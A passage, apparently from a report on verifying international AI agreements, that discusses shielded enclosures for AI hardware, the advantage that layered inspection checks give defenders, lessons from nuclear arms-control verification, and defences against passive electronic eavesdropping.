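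An inner enclosure still depends on the host for water, power and permission to operate. In the 2010 exercise, fire and explosives rules restricted the inspectors more than they had expected. An AI site's host might insist on its own smoke detectors inside the shield, each an electronic device that the parties didn't choose. The parties should agree on the detectors in advance and supply ones that both have inspected.

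A dedicated building is another option. Norway and the United Kingdom report that delegates at a 2011 workshop thought one might make warhead verification easier but could be too expensive. A single AI rack needs much less space than a warhead dismantlement plant, and a portable enclosure should cost less than a dedicated building for either.

### Whether the defender has the advantage

A calculation supports MIRI's argument that layered checks favour the defender. If five independent checks each have a 30% chance of catching a cheat, there is an 83% chance that at least one will. A cheat who tries the same trick in three tests has about a 1 in 210 chance of escaping detection in all of them. The checks are unlikely to be fully independent, since a state that can hide a device from X-rays may also know how to hide it from a radio search. Still, each additional check gives the cheat another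 chance to make a mistake.

The nuclear record offers some support. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failures in the strongest monitoring system for each of three types of treaty. Weaker earlier systems repeatedly missed secret nuclear facilities. States also accepted inspectors and equipment close to sensitive information, which Baker takes as a sign that they might do the same for AI. But those inspectors were looking for missiles, explosions and nuclear material, which are much easier to detect than someone recording an electrical current.

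More checks don't help against passive listening if none of them can detect it. MIRI limits its argument to catching hidden workloads, and says the attacker has the advantage when the defender has to guard a secret, because one mistake can be enough to reveal it. A listener can also keep the recording for years and analyze it again with better software.

The shield therefore has to work even if the listener is never caught, and the parties can measure whether it does. An attenuation test shows the most that any listener outside could receive, provided that the shield stays the same during the real run. Seals, guards and test tones are meant to ensure this, and layered checks work against this kind of tampering. They also work against a recorder hidden inside the shield, because somebody has to install it before the test and recover it afterwards.
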